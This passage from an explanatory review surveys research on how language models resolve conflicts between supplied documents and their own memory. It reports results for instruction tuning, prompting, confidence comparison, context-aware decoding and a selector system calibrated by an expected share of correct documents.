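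Relying less on the text helps when the text is false. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions were much more likely to reject a short false statement, but both versions followed a falsehood in a coherent passage 88% to 100% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that untuned models were generally at least as easy to sway as tuned ones, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with the text 18% more than the untuned one. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tuning reduced the average harm from added context by 40% to 70% in each model family but never removed it.

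These results are compatible, because a model can become less responsive to all documents without getting better at telling true from false ones. Developers can also train a model to rely more on documents. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the share of old answers on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited passages rose by 7 points for new questions whose answers were not in the training data, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% for the training questions.

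In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned on examples with supplied text depend more on that text and both store and use less parametric knowledge. This suits a system that leaves rare facts to documents, but it also leaves the model with less knowledge for catching errors in them. Training a model to stay faithful to supplied text can also make it worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), such training lowered the instruction-following scores of the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna by 37.9%.

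Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a marker to training examples that depend on the supplied text. Users can then include the same marker in a prompt to make the model give more weight to the supplied text, but they have to know when to use it.

### Prompts and other methods for resolving conflicts

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all five models repeated the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, the three closed models repeated it about 6% to 12% of the time. But the second instruction is a poor default for rare facts, because it also tells the model to disregard a correct document. Even with this instruction, Claude repeated the false answer for 12% of the least-viewed subjects and none of the most-viewed ones.

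The right instruction depends on the task too. Someone who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what it states, even if it is wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that the effect of a conflict between the document and the model's memory depends on what knowledge the task requires. It warns that blindly following the supplied text could be especially harmful when models evaluate other text.

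Another approach is to compare the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document. Wu and colleagues kept whichever answer had the higher average token probability, after converting the probabilities to percentiles because models are usually overconfident when they have a document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of all cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Such errors would matter more outside these tests, where most documents are usually correct.

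Adding more documents had a similar trade-off. With four related documents alongside the altered one, GPT-4o failed to keep a correct remembered answer 38% of the time, down from 58% without them. Claude Opus's rate fell from 29% to 24%, but it also became less likely to use a correct document (78%, down from 90%).

Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the model's probabilities for each token with and without the document, then gives extra weight to tokens that the document makes more likely. A variant, AdaCAD, increases that weight when the two sets of probabilities differ more. Pham Van and Tran object that a large difference shows that the document and the model's memory conflict, but not which is right. When the document's answer was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if Llama 3.1 8B had learned the right answer and 0.367 if it hadn't, a difference within the margin of error.

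The extra weight helped when the supplied facts were correct and hurt when they were false. With correct facts, AdaCAD scored 66.8 on GRACE, compared with 55.7 for ordinary Llama. When Llama could answer a question by itself but the supplied answer was wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. Ordinary Llama did so 20% of the time and declined more often. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for favoring either the document or memory and proposes a more flexible one called TCR. In Pham Van and Tran's tests, TCR also scored lower overall than ordinary Llama, 17.0 to 27.5.

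Pham Van and Tran's own system keeps the supplied facts and the model's memory separate for longer. The model first writes notes on what it remembers about each supplied fact. It does this six times, on the assumption that the notes will stay the same where it has learned the fact and vary where it is guessing. A small network uses the results to estimate the probability that each note is true. The model then states what the supplied facts imply and what its memory implies. Finally, a selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

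The user tells the selector what share of documents to expect to be right, π. The selector was trained with a share of 0.25, so it adjusts the probability P of any answer that comes from the document:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)). An answer with a probability of 50% at the original setting rises to 92% if the user expects 80% of documents to be right. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50% and otherwise declines.

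On questions that Qwen could answer by itself, it was right 8% of the time when it just read the wrong facts and 67% of the time when it wrote notes first. With Qwen, the whole system scored 45.3 on GRACE, and the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The system's advantage disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, where following the document is already the best rule.

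The system did worse on data it wasn't developed on. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were altered, it scored 11 points higher than ordinary Llama but lower than GenRead, which mostly ignores the documents. The selector was also badly overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. A user would need a realistic value for π, and the pages about an obscure journal may be much less reliable than the average page.

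The results were worst where the model had the least knowledge, as is the case with most rare facts. Qwen by itself got 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law wrong. The new system scored 2.0 on this set, compared with 11.4 when Qwen was just given the document. Setting π to 0.99, which makes the system trust almost every document, raised its score to 8.8.
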